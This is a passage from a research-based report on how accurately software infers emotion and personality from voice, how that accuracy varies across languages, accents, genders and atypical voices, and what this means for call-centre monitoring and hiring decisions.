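Here *x* is the program's score and *y* the listeners' average, *μ* is a mean, *σ²* a variance and *σ<sub>xy</sub>* the covariance. As with an ordinary correlation, random guessing gives about 0, but this measure also falls if the program's scores are too high, too low or too bunched together. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that won the part of the challenge that used scales, with 0.68 for arousal, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.68 means the program would order two random clips correctly by arousal about three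 times in four.

Arousal has long been easier than valence to score from sound, because delight and fury can be equally loud and high-pitched, but recent systems do almost as well on valence. Busso and colleagues report 0.72 for both scales on their main test set, using a model that receives only the recording.

Much of this comes from the words spoken. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, traced the success of networks like wav2vec 2.0 on valence to what they learn about language in training. ASOM, which uses the sound-processing part of a speech recognition program, even scores higher on valence (0.74) than on arousal (0.67). Adding a transcript to the model built by Lertpetchpun and colleagues raised its development set scores from 0.70 to 0.73 for valence and from 0.65 to 0.67 for arousal. These gains understate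 the contribution of the words, since the model could already pick up some of them from the audio.

None of these studies reports an exact share for valence, but Bellver-Soler and colleagues measured one for the eight emotion categories. With only a transcript, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 84% of the score it reached with the recording. They also tested the models on 21 other datasets. On the four where the wording reveals the emotion, the best language model outscored ASOM, 0.55 to 0.49. On the other 17, where a transcript doesn't help, ASOM scored higher, 0.42 to 0.28.

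This affects the agent as well as the caller. If a "negative" label mostly reflects negative words, an agent who handles lost parcels will score worse than one who takes new orders, however kindly he speaks.

### From perceived to felt emotion

All these scores measure how well a program's output matches listeners' judgments or an actor's instructions. They don't measure how well it can tell what a speaker feels, a limit that also affects claims to detect lies.

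The best-known objection comes from research on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) concluded that people often do not scowl when they are angry and sometimes scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express an emotion also varies with person, situation and culture. Inferring anger from a scowl would require that angry people scowl reliably and that other people rarely do.

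The findings about facial muscles can't be applied to the voice, which might be more or less revealing than the face. But the two requirements apply to any outward sign of emotion. Both are harder to meet in phone work, where an agent whose job is to sound cheerful may be miserable and a caller may shout only because the line is bad.

Some evidence suggests that vocal expression varies from person to person. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Speech Emotion Recognition and Personality*, note that systems trained on a particular speaker usually outperform general ones. In their own experiment on IEMOCAP, adding personality ratings of the speaker raised the concordance for valence from 0.70 to 0.79. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters judged each character's personality from the same conversation whose emotions the program had to score. Someone who quarrelled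 throughout would get a low rating for agreeableness, and the program would then use that rating to predict negative speech.

Listeners can identify emotion in a stranger's voice far more accurately than by guessing, even when the words are meaningless. In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Language and Culture*, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) played meaningless sentences spoken by German actors to people in nine countries. Given five options, including neutral, listeners chose the intended emotion 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the actors were trying to communicate emotion, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's voices reveal feelings they aren't trying to express or are trying to hide.

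A more direct test is to ask speakers how they feel and compare their answers with their recordings. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* points out that most such research has compared different people, and that few studies have followed changes within one person. The studies that have done so disagree:

- Weidman, Sun and colleagues, in *(Not) Hearing Happiness*, asked people to report repeatedly how happy they were and to provide recordings. Machine learning on the acoustic features predicted changes in happy mood barely better than chance, and human listeners did not do much better.
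- *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* used recordings that students in Texas made up to three times a day for three weeks, each after a short questionnaire. The samples did contain information about how the students said they felt. The study presents speech as a possible complement to such reports.
- *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* found that students' voices differed between their good and bad days. For stress, only measures of talking and wording tracked the changes. Loneliness had no reliable link with the voice at all.

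The first study used only sound, which may partly explain its poor result. The third found no reliable link between speech and the arousal students reported, which is surprising because arousal is what acoustic measures usually capture best. The reason may be that people can feel tense without sounding tense.

Self-reports are also imperfect, since people may misjudge their feelings or not want to admit them. Still, these studies support claims about what someone feels much less strongly than the benchmark scores might suggest.

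### Many calls and single calls

A program that is often wrong about individual calls can still detect a change across many calls. Suppose it flags half of the angry callers and one in ten of the others. In a month when 1,000 of a shop's 10,000 callers are angry, it flags 1,400 calls, 900 of them wrongly. The shop then switches to a worse courier and 1,500 callers are angry, so the program flags 1,600 calls. Chance alone would rarely add 200 flags, so the manager has good reason to check the deliveries, even though 850 of the 1,600 flags are wrong.

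This works only if the error rate stays the same. If a new phone system makes voices sound harsher, the program might flag 12% of the calm callers instead of 10%. It would then flag 1,580 calls even though callers were no angrier than before, and the manager might blame the courier for an increase caused by the phones. Someone has to listen to a random sample of calls each month to check that the error rate hasn't changed.

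Averaging helps less when assessing one employee. It cancels random errors, but an agent with a naturally loud voice would get a misleading score on every call, and averaging a thousand calls would only make the error look more certain. Comparing the agent's scores with earlier ones avoids some of this error, and the study of good and bad days offers some support for this. However, a drop in score could still come from a cold, a new headset or a month of harder calls.

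The evidence supports very few conclusions about one person in one call. A flag may justify listening to the recording, but it cannot establish that the agent was rude or the caller distressed. Scores are even less trustworthy when the speaker's language or accent is rare in the training data.

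## How accurately can personality be inferred from speech?

Software is much better at predicting how listeners will rate a speaker's personality than at predicting the speaker's own questionnaire scores. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) tested both on the same recordings in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. They collected mock job interviews from 1,073 people, mostly American students and some online workers. Research assistants rated each person on the Big Five from the videos, and 841 of the interviewees also rated themselves.

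The researchers then trained programs on the interviewees' words, the sound of their voices and their facial movements. They trained each program on one group of interviewees and tested it on groups of different people who had answered different questions. The table shows the average correlations.

| Trait | Speakers' and raters' scores | Program and speakers' scores | Program and raters' scores |
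|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Neuroticism (measured as its opposite, emotional stability) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Raters and software judge speakers from the same few minutes of video, whereas speakers who fill in a questionnaire about themselves draw on years of self-knowledge. The raters' scores also differ considerably from the speakers' own. For conscientiousness, the two correlate at only 0.09, so even a program that reproduced the raters' scores exactly would match the speakers' own scores no better.

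Having fewer self-ratings to learn from doesn't explain why the programs predicted them less accurately. In one group, 382 speakers had self-ratings and 432 had observer ratings, but programs trained on that group still averaged 0.09 for self-ratings and 0.41 for observer ratings.

Other studies have predicted self-ratings better. Marrero and colleagues' correlation of about 0.32 came from vocal features alone. Hickman and colleagues also cite a program trained on Facebook posts and nearly 70,000 questionnaires that reached 0.38. An employer with years of an agent's calls might therefore do better than these short interviews suggest, although calls about parcels reveal less about a person than Facebook posts do.

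### What a correlation means for one person

If predicted and true scores are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation *r*, the chance that the program places someone on the correct side of the median is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from drawing the two scores as arrows from a single point, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. Each person is a dot that is equally likely to lie in any direction from that point, and is above the median on a score if the dot lies on the side that score's arrow points to. The two scores fall on different sides of the median only when the dot is in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the arrows. When *r* is 0, the arrows are at right angles and the wedges cover half the circle, so the program is right half the time.

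A program whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 would be right 56% of the time, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise that to about 60%. In the table, the correlation of 0.64 for rater-judged extraversion corresponds to 72%, and the correlation of 0.04 for self-rated conscientiousness corresponds to 51%. To be right 90% of the time, a program would need a correlation of about 0.95.

### The 2012 challenge

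The first open contest in this field used only listeners' ratings. *The INTERSPEECH 2012 Speaker Trait Challenge*, by Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, describes the contest's 640 clips of 322 speakers from French-language Swiss radio news. Most clips were ten seconds long. Eleven judges rated every clip on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. They signed a declaration that they did not understand French, so they had to rely on the sound of the voice.

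For each trait, a clip counted as "high" if at least six judges scored it above their own average. A six-to-five split therefore counted the same as a unanimous vote. Competing programs had to sort 201 test clips into high and low, and guessing would give an unweighted average recall of 50%. One of the organisers' own systems, which used 6,125 acoustic measurements, scored as follows:

- conscientiousness: 80%
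- extraversion: 76%
- neuroticism: 66%
- agreeableness: 60%
- openness: 58%

*A Survey on Perceived Speaker Traits*, by Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, reports that only two of the eleven teams that entered a competition beat the organisers' results. Most of the accuracy came from very simple cues. A single measure of how loudness changed over time reached 69% on extraversion.

The high score for conscientiousness may be partly due to the program learning to recognise broadcasters. News bulletins usually mix trained presenters with members of the public, and a presenter's fluent delivery may sound organised and reliable to strangers.

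The judges agreed only weakly with one another. The average correlation between two judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the trait, a range the survey describes as typical when people rate strangers.

The organisers kept every test speaker out of the training data. This matters because a program tested on people from its training data can do well by matching each voice to the label it was trained on. The survey describes a study that reached 95% accuracy on self-rated extraversion with only 12 speakers, who played tour operators in a series of conversations. Even if no speaker appeared in both training and testing, 12 people are too few to show that the method works on anyone else.

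### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems rely heavily on language models, and their results are still modest. PersonaTAB, which Inoue and colleagues built from existing tools, needed no training on labelled speakers, so all 190 people in the English phone calls used to test it were new to the system. Its correlations with listeners' ratings were 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.17 for openness, 0.14 for agreeableness and 0.12 for neuroticism. Even for extraversion, the system would correctly place a speaker in the upper or lower half of listeners' ratings only about 59% of the time.

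Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, tried to predict speakers' self-ratings on a personality questionnaire using only transcripts of their speech. They asked 374 people in China, mostly young working adults with degrees, to look at a picture of numbered characters and say which one they most resembled at work, with family and with friends, and which ones they liked most and least. The best method's predictions had an average correlation of 0.26 with the self-ratings. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict and openness the hardest.

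That is well above what the interview programs achieved for self-ratings, but the task was easier. Most answers to the first three questions were direct self-descriptions, and the participants had completed the personality questionnaire only a day before. A caller asking about a parcel would say much less about their own personality.

Yang and Li also found that asking a language model for a score directly can be misleading. The model ranked people somewhat correctly, especially on extraversion, but its scores were less accurate than giving everyone the average. It tended to rate disagreeable and careless people too favourably and to underestimate high neuroticism. The best method avoided much of this error by adjusting its scores to match real questionnaire results, but a manager who pastes a transcript into a chatbot would skip that step.

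A larger collection, *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), contains recorded interviews with 646 native English speakers in the United States applying for a fictitious management traineeship. It includes both self-ratings and ratings by trained psychologists, so researchers can compare the two. Both use HEXACO, a model similar to the Big Five with honesty-humility as a sixth trait. Four of the six interview questions each targeted one trait. For example, applicants described how they behave when they join a new team, which targeted extraversion. The psychologists' ratings were more reliable when based on answers to these four questions, which suggests that a general recording is a poorer source than one designed for assessing personality.

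High agreement between raters can also be misleading. When Gao and colleagues had people rate the characters in IEMOCAP's acted conversations, the raters agreed far more closely than the judges of the radio clips. The researchers had discarded contradictory answers, which may have raised the agreement, and actors make their characters easy to read. But the ratings partly reflected the characters' emotions. Agreeableness correlated at 0.51 with how pleasant the speech sounded, and neuroticism at −0.45.

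### Why extraversion is easiest

Extraverts tend to talk more and with more energy, both of which a microphone can record. In the interview study by Hickman and colleagues, more words, a louder voice, faster speech and more variation in smiling raised the predicted extraversion score in all three groups. An observer can notice all of these within a minute. Worry and curiosity are mostly private, so strangers have less to go on when they rate neuroticism or openness.

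Extraversion is also the trait on which speakers and raters agreed most. In an earlier experiment that Schuller and colleagues describe, researchers used the pitch and loudness of 96 people's everyday conversations to predict whether each person's self-rating on a trait was in the upper or lower half. Only the predictions for extraversion were better than chance, with 65% accuracy.

The pattern has exceptions. Conscientiousness came first in the 2012 challenge, and neuroticism was slightly ahead when programs predicted self-ratings from interviews. The weakest results also depend on whether programs predict self-ratings or raters' impressions. The interviews carried almost no signal of self-rated conscientiousness, but the programs predicted raters' impressions of it fairly well. They predicted neuroticism poorly in both cases.

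Scores for different traits may also measure much the same thing. When Hickman and colleagues applied programs trained on one group of students to another group, the extraversion and openness scores correlated at 0.68, compared with 0.43 for the raters' scores. *Joint Modeling of Big Five and HEXACO for Multimodal Apparent Personality-trait Recognition* (2025) reports a similar problem in a system whose overall performance rivalled that of human raters. A report that charts five separate trait scores for an applicant can therefore suggest more detail than the software has found.

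### Voice, words and face

Hickman and colleagues measured how much weight their programs gave to the voice, words and face when predicting the personality scores that raters gave. For extraversion, the voice had 38% of the weight, words 34% and the face 28%. For conscientiousness, words had 54%, the voice 36% and the face 9%. For each of the other three traits, words had at least 80%.

These weights don't show how accurate a program would be with only one kind of evidence, and they can change with the questions. For extraversion, words had 17.5% of the weight in one group and 60% in another, although the programs were about equally accurate. The results from *AVI-Personality* also favour words. The best systems there combined words, voice and face, but they did only modestly better than systems that used text alone.

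Some cues look sensible, but others would be hard to defend to an applicant. Saying "help" and "love" raised the agreeableness score in all three groups, but so did a voice without hoarseness, so someone with a sore throat could score lower. Long words raised the conscientiousness score, and saying "OK" or "yes" a lot lowered it. Applicants who learned of these cues might try to raise their scores by talking longer and louder, and Hickman and colleagues note that nobody knows how well the programs would resist such faking.

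Software that scores words also needs training on similar speech. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, applied an existing program, trained on Twitter posts, to interview transcripts. They found no evidence that its extraversion or conscientiousness scores were valid, and its neuroticism scores tended to correlate in the wrong direction. When the programs trained on interviews were tested on new interview questions, their average correlation with raters' scores fell only from 0.41 to 0.37.

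### Repeat interviews and job performance

A personality score should stay about the same from one week to the next. To check this, Hickman and colleagues had 99 students answer the same questions twice, 16 days apart on average. For programs trained on raters' scores, the correlations between the two occasions were:

- extraversion: 0.70
- conscientiousness: 0.65
- openness: 0.52
- agreeableness: 0.43
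- neuroticism: 0.23

By the median formula, about 75% of applicants would fall in the same half both times for extraversion, but only 57% for neuroticism. Scores from personality questionnaires are more stable, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 even after six years.

Two programs can also disagree about the same person. When the researchers compared one program's scores from the first interview with another's from the second, the correlation was 0.66 for extraversion but only 0.05 for neuroticism. The programs differed only in which group of people they were trained on. One company's software could therefore rate an applicant as calm while another's rates the same applicant as anxious.

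A stable score can still be wrong. Scores from the programs trained on self-rated neuroticism had a correlation of 0.76 between the two interviews, but 0.10 with new speakers' self-ratings, so most of what the programs consistently measured was not neuroticism.

Hickman and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict job performance, and they write that employers need such evidence to justify using the scores. As a first step, they compared the scores with students' academic records. Some scores had weak links with school grades and admission tests, but none had a statistically significant correlation with college grades. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, a study of similar software that scores job skills, attributes the lack of consensus about how well such tools work to a shortage of published research.

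If a vendor's scores match recruiters' opinions of the same interviews, the scores could save recruiters time, but the match doesn't show that people with high scores do the job better.

### Advertisers and employers

Even a weak prediction of personality can be profitable for an advertiser. Suppose a travel company has 100,000 customers and two versions of an advertisement, one showing parties and the other quiet walks. If the version suits a customer's personality, 3% buy, and otherwise 2% do. If the company sends the versions at random, it sells 2,500 holidays. A program whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with customers' actual personalities picks the right version for 56% of them, which raises sales to 2,560. The program is worth using if scoring the customers costs less than the profit on the 60 extra sales, and a customer who gets the wrong version loses very little.

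Suppose the parcel agent is one of 1,000 applicants for a new job, and the employer rejects the half with the lowest predicted conscientiousness. With the same correlation of 0.2, the 500 rejected applicants would include 220 from the more conscientious half. Rejecting people at random would wrongly exclude 250. With the correlation of 0.04 that the interview programs achieved for self-rated conscientiousness, about 244 would be wrongly excluded.

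Even these figures are only for inferring personality, while the employer wants to predict job performance. If the program's score correlates 0.2 with conscientiousness, conscientiousness correlates 0.2 with job performance, and the score has no other link to performance, then the score correlates 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with performance. The employer would place an applicant in the correct half for performance about 51% of the time. A company that hires thousands of people might still gain slightly on average, but each applicant it wrongly rejects loses a job. The company is unlikely to discover those mistakes, because it never sees the rejected applicants at work.

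## Does accuracy hold across languages, accents and speakers?

Emotion recognition software usually becomes less accurate when recordings differ from its training data, even when the language is the same. Researchers measure the loss by testing a program on new speakers from the same dataset, on another dataset in the same language, or on another language. For example, a program trained on one shop's calls could be tested on calls from that shop's new customers, from a different company's customers, or from customers in another country who speak another language.

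In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) compared systems on acted speech in four languages. They used the same five emotions for each language, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of their best system, which used TRILLsson, a network built to capture how people speak rather than what they say.

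| Test dataset | Trained on CREMA-D | Trained on the test dataset's own clips |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (English) | 80% | 80% |
| RAVDESS (English) | 72% | 96% |
| Emo-DB (German) | 79% | 99% |
| AESDD (Greek) | 68% | 93% |
| MESD (Mexican Spanish) | 52% | 89% |

The program trained on CREMA-D's English speakers did better on German than on the second English dataset, but only because the German clips are easy. The gap between the columns measures the loss of accuracy more fairly. It is 24 points for the second English dataset, 19 for German, 25 for Greek and 37 for Spanish, so accuracy fell about as much on another English dataset as on German or Greek. The loss on Spanish may be larger partly because the clips are single words, some of them spoken by children.

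The paper does not say whether any actors appear in both the training and test clips, so the 80% result on CREMA-D may come partly from testing on voices the system heard in training. The effect is probably small, since a system from *EmoBox* (2024), an earlier benchmark that did separate the actors, reached 76% on CREMA-D with six emotions.

A system's good score on one dataset is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Systems built on two other networks, WavLM and Whisper, were each right 71% of the time on CREMA-D, but on the second English dataset the Whisper system was right 65% of the time and the WavLM system 32%.

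Programs that detect Parkinson's disease from speech show a similar pattern. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), their accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points in the mildest test, 12.5 in a harder one and 16.3 when the language also changed.

### Well-covered and poorly covered languages

Zhang and colleagues built the VoxEmo benchmark from 35 datasets in 15 languages. English and Mandarin account for 88% of its roughly 714 hours of speech.

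| Language | Hours of labelled speech |
|---|---|
| English | 403 |
| Mandarin, including Taiwanese Mandarin | 181 |
| Datasets that mix English and Mandarin | 47 |
| Thai | 42 |
| German | 13 |
| Bangla | 8 |
| Italian | 7 |
| Persian, Polish | 3 each |
| Amharic, Russian | 2 each |
| French | 1.4 |
| Greek, Turkish, Urdu, Spanish | less than 1 each |

One actor recorded 12 of the benchmark's 13 hours of German speech. The benchmark has about 12 minutes of Spanish and no Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese or Japanese. Outside English and Mandarin, its only recordings labeled as natural are 400 clips from Urdu talk shows.

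A model can score well on a language even with little data. Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned on two hours of Amharic from 65 speakers, reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 on five emotions. It scored 0.75 on an Italian dataset with 6,902 clips and 0.30 on another Italian dataset with 588, so the size of a dataset can matter more than its language. All of these datasets contain acted speech, so the Amharic score is little evidence of how well the model would work on real phone calls in Amharic.

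For natural speech, the best evidence comes from *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (Halmai and Gosztolya, 2026), which trained a network on 104 hours of English podcasts and tested it on similar recordings in Taiwanese Mandarin. Without any Mandarin training, its scores were mostly 0.05 to 0.1 below those of a network trained on 102 hours of Mandarin. With ten hours of Mandarin added, it matched the Mandarin network on arousal, with a concordance of about 0.55. Matching it on valence took 20 hours, and both networks still reached only 0.27. A shortage of Mandarin data was therefore not the main obstacle to scoring valence, though Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the network's earlier training, mostly on English, held it back.

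### Why accuracy falls

In tone languages, pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean "mother" with a high, level pitch and "horse" with a low, dipping one. A program trained on English might wrongly label such a pitch change as a shift in emotion.

Recording conditions can matter more than how closely two languages are related. Mi, Ma and Toda (2026), in *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested programs on four emotions. On German speech, a program trained on Mandarin had an unweighted average recall of 85%, while one trained on English reached only 52%, even though English is much closer to German. The English clips came from the sitcom *Friends*, while the Mandarin and German clips were scripted recordings by individual speakers. The German test had only 38 clips, so the exact figures are unreliable,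 but the difference is too large for a few clips to explain.

Norms of expression also differ. Korean speakers tend to lower their pitch to be polite, as an earlier section described, and a program that has learned to associate low, slow speech with sadness could mark a courteous agent as unhappy. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) raises an objection beyond accuracy, arguing that software that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion implies that the others are not normal. An agent whose pay depends on the score would have to adopt the approved style, however difficult he found it.

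Labels can reflect the judgements of a culture other than the speaker's. If raters who speak only English label Korean calls, the program learns how those calls sound to outsiders. It may then score very well on a test labelled by the same raters, because the test labels contain the same misunderstandings.

People also find emotion harder to recognise in unfamiliar speech. In the experiment by Scherer, Banse and Wallbott with German actors, German listeners chose the intended emotion 74% of the time and Indonesian listeners 52%, both well above chance. Accuracy tended to be lower the less similar the listeners' language was to German. The 22-point gap may overstate the advantage of hearing one's own group, because the Germans may have been better at the task in general. The experiment had no Indonesian speakers, so this can't be ruled out.

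*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Jeon and colleagues in which a change of language affected people less than it affected software. That software is now old, and the 2026 paper notes that few studies have compared people and programs directly.

### Gender, age, accent and race

A program can make more mistakes about one group than another, or it can shift one group's scores in a particular direction, such as towards anger. Scores can shift even when the program is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women call the shop, and 100 of each are angry. The program flags 70 of the angry men and 100 of the calm ones. It flags 40 of the angry women and 70 of the calm ones. It makes 130 mistakes about each group, so it is 87% accurate for both, yet it flags 170 men and only 110 women.

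There is more evidence on gender than on other speaker traits. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, used English podcast clips, 24,466 from men and 24,552 from women, to build programs that recognise emotion in Taiwanese Mandarin. They had more than 9,000 Mandarin clips from each gender. The programs decided whether a clip expressed a given emotion, so guessing would give an average recall of 50%. For anger, one program scored 65% on men and 68% on women in English, but 58% and 72% in Mandarin. Another scored 64% on Mandarin-speaking men and 48% on women, so the gap can favour either gender. The paper also gives two sets of Mandarin anger results for one method, and they favour opposite genders. Gaps this unstable are hard to correct, and training on nearly equal numbers of clips from men and women did not prevent them.

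*Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) examined sex, age, race and ethnicity together. The researchers fine-tuned two networks on CREMA-D, which has 48 male and 43 female actors, and estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the errors. Sex contributed most, and both networks made larger errors on men's happy clips, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18 (zero means no effect). Race and ethnicity mostly scored below 0.08 in either direction.

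This is weak evidence that accuracy is similar across racial groups. The researchers split the clips at random, so the same actors probably appeared in both the training and test data, and differences could be larger for new speakers. Their measure also combines missed emotions with false alarms, so it cannot show whether the networks wrongly labelled some groups as angry more often than others.

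Amazon's Halo used more positive words for men than for women who acted the same emotions. The test covered one product and used actors, so it does not support a general rule about which gender software favours.

The evidence on race includes text as well as sound. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) ran emotion software on 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. The software predicted more anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less joy (−0.10) in neighbourhoods with a higher share of African American residents. People in those neighbourhoods might have posted angrier tweets, so the correlations alone do not prove that the software was wrong. To check its accuracy, the researchers had people label 875 tweets. For tweets rich in African American Vernacular English, they used only the labels of African Americans fluent in it. They conclude that the software reinforces a racial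 stereotype. A product that scores call transcripts could have the same fault, but a test on tweets cannot show how a program would score the sound of a voice.

*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danes aged 55 to 82. Each person performed four emotions in Danish and English, using the sentence "It is time to get ready". The software's scores matched the intended emotion about equally well for both age groups and both languages. But a comparison of two groups of 12 can usually detect only a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. The researchers also cite a survey of 92 AI datasets, only five of which included people over 65.

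The clearest measurements of how accents affect accuracy come from tasks related to emotion and personality inference, not from that inference itself. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier findings that speech systems recognise some accents and dialects less well. If a system transcribes "I'm not happy" as "I'm now happy", a program that scores the transcript will get the sentiment backwards.

Audio language models can also respond to the accent itself. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), the speaker's accent and gender changed LLaMA-Omni's answers but hardly affected Qwen2-Audio's. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues gave models identical scripts in different voices and found that the models were less fair when the voice conveyed a demographic difference than when the text stated it. Both papers measure biased answers rather than errors in emotion scores. A company has good reason to test such a model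 on its callers' accents before using it to rate their moods.

### Atypical voices

Illness, disability and a second language can change the speech features that software uses to score emotion. Researchers also use eGeMAPS, a standard set of acoustic measurements designed partly for studying emotion, to look for Parkinson's disease. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) uses it to study autism in Finnish, French and Slovak speech. Such measurements don't directly show whether a flat pitch comes from boredom, Parkinson's disease or the speaker's ordinary way of talking.

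How far this affects emotion scores is much less certain:

- **Hoarseness.** In the interview study by Hickman and colleagues, a hoarse voice lowered predicted agreeableness. That a hoarse caller would also sound angrier to software is a reasonable worry.
- **Dysarthria**, a difficulty in controlling the muscles of speech. *CO-VADA* cites evidence that speech systems perform significantly worse for people with such disorders. Wrong transcripts would mislead any program that scores the words, but the size of the effect on emotion scores is unclear.
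- **Stammering.** Repeated sounds and long pauses could look like nervousness. This is an inference from how the software works, not a measured result.
- **Autism.** Some autistic people speak with unusual intonation, which a program trained on other speakers might misread. The study of children tested whether software could detect autism, not whether it misjudged their emotions.
- **Depression.** Slow, quiet speech could make a depressed agent seem bored or unfriendly to customers. If the program labelled him "sad" instead, it might be right and expose his illness to his manager.
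- **Second-language speech.** The Danish speakers' emotions came across about as well in English as in Danish, but they repeated one short, rehearsed sentence. In a pilot study, some had trouble pronouncing "unfortunately" and "available", words that an agent might need on every other call.

A program can have high average accuracy and still be wrong about every speaker with an atypical voice. If these speakers make up 2% of callers, those errors lower its overall accuracy by at most two percentage points.

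### Personality in other languages

Most of the personality studies described earlier each covered a single language. Korean listeners rated Korean speakers, American raters judged American interviewees, and Chinese participants answered a questionnaire about themselves. None of these studies trained a program in one language and tested it in another, so they cannot show whether an extraversion score means the same thing for Korean and American speakers.

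The Swiss radio experiment comes closest to a cross-language test because its judges did not understand the French they heard, but it did not compare their impressions with those of French speakers.

Accuracy probably does not hold across languages. A program trained on Twitter posts failed on interview transcripts even though both were in English. Languages also differ in typical pitch, speed and level of politeness, and software could mistake any of these differences for personality. If an international employer ranked applicants from several countries on one scale, the ranking might partly reflect the languages they spoke.

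### More varied data

Training on more languages helps a model recognize emotion in a language it hasn't been trained on. In experiments by Mi and colleagues, average recall on an unfamiliar language was 59% after training on one other language and 73% after training on four. A method that teaches the network to group clips by emotion, whatever the language, and to ignore who is speaking raised recall to 82%. Training on the target language itself gave 92%. Most of the speech was acted, so the improvement on real calls could be smaller.

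The amount of new data needed can be manageable. The 20 hours of Mandarin that Halmai and Gosztolya needed for valence came to 9,747 clips, or about 29,000 ratings with at least three raters per clip. A large company could afford that for a major language but might not pay for it for a language with few speakers. The recordings can come from podcasts instead of customers' calls. New datasets also cover speech that older ones left out. For example, *EM2LDL* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset in which speakers switch between English, Mandarin and Cantonese within an utterance, as people often do in Hong Kong and Macao.

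Developers can also artificially vary the voices in their training data. *CO-VADA* uses voice conversion to give a clip another speaker's voice while keeping the emotion, to make the program less likely to link an emotion with one kind of speaker. However, changing the voice would not add another culture's way of expressing anger.

### Calibration to the individual

Calibration compares each recording with the same person's usual speech:

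$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Here *x* is the score for the new call, *m* is the speaker's average and *s* is the usual spread of that speaker's scores. Suppose the parcel agent has a naturally loud voice, and his arousal scores average 5.0 out of 7 with a spread of 0.5. A call scored 5.2 looks agitated compared with his team's average of 4.0, but it is only 0.4 spreads above his own average, which is normal for him.

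This could help people with accents, hoarse voices or speech disorders, because the program no longer compares them with everyone else. But if the agent was depressed when the company recorded his baseline, the program would treat his depression as normal and might classify his recovery as agitation. A baseline also cannot help if the program responds to the wrong feature.

Calibration reduces misjudgement but requires a considerable loss of privacy. With 25 typical calls, the standard error of the agent's average is a fifth of his usual spread, so the company needs many recordings of him and must keep at least a summary of them. The caller rings once a year, so the company would have to link her calls over many years through her account or a voiceprint, a numerical representation of a voice used to identify the speaker. A good baseline also makes it easier to notice when someone is ill,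 tired or distressed.

### Group audits

An audit compares a program's errors and average scores across groups. Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) propose a set of such tests, with thresholds for fairness, in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*. Several of these researchers worked for audEERING, a company that sells voice analysis. The company's white paper on its technology also includes fairness among the tests (audEERING, 2026). A buyer should still ask for the size of each group and its results, since a vendor that chooses both the test speakers and the thresholds can make the tests easy to pass.

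Small audits miss important differences in accuracy between groups. If a program detects about 60% of angry callers, an audit needs roughly 1,500 angry clips from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point gap. If one call in ten is angry, that means 15,000 calls per group, and more if the same people call repeatedly. Few companies would ever have enough calls from people who stammer or have dysarthria.

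An audit also has to cover the people the company will use the program on. When Upadhyay and colleagues applied a standard fairness correction to the English data, one measure of the gender gap for anger fell from 0.38 to 0.16 in English and from 0.53 to 0.32 in Mandarin, which left the Mandarin gap twice as wide as the English one. Their own method adjusted for both languages and brought Mandarin recall for anger to 68% for men and 70% for women. Overall recall fell by one to three points, a small loss compared with how much the gap narrowed. However, training it requires knowing the gender of the Mandarin speakers.

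The same difficulty applies to race, disability and health. To check whether software treats disabled callers fairly, a company must know which callers are disabled, and guessing from their voices would be another inference about a personal attribute. The company can instead test the software on paid volunteers who consent to share these details, so it needs no such records about its customers. However, volunteers acting out a complaint may sound quite different from customers with a real one.

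## How do employers use voice analysis on staff and applicants?

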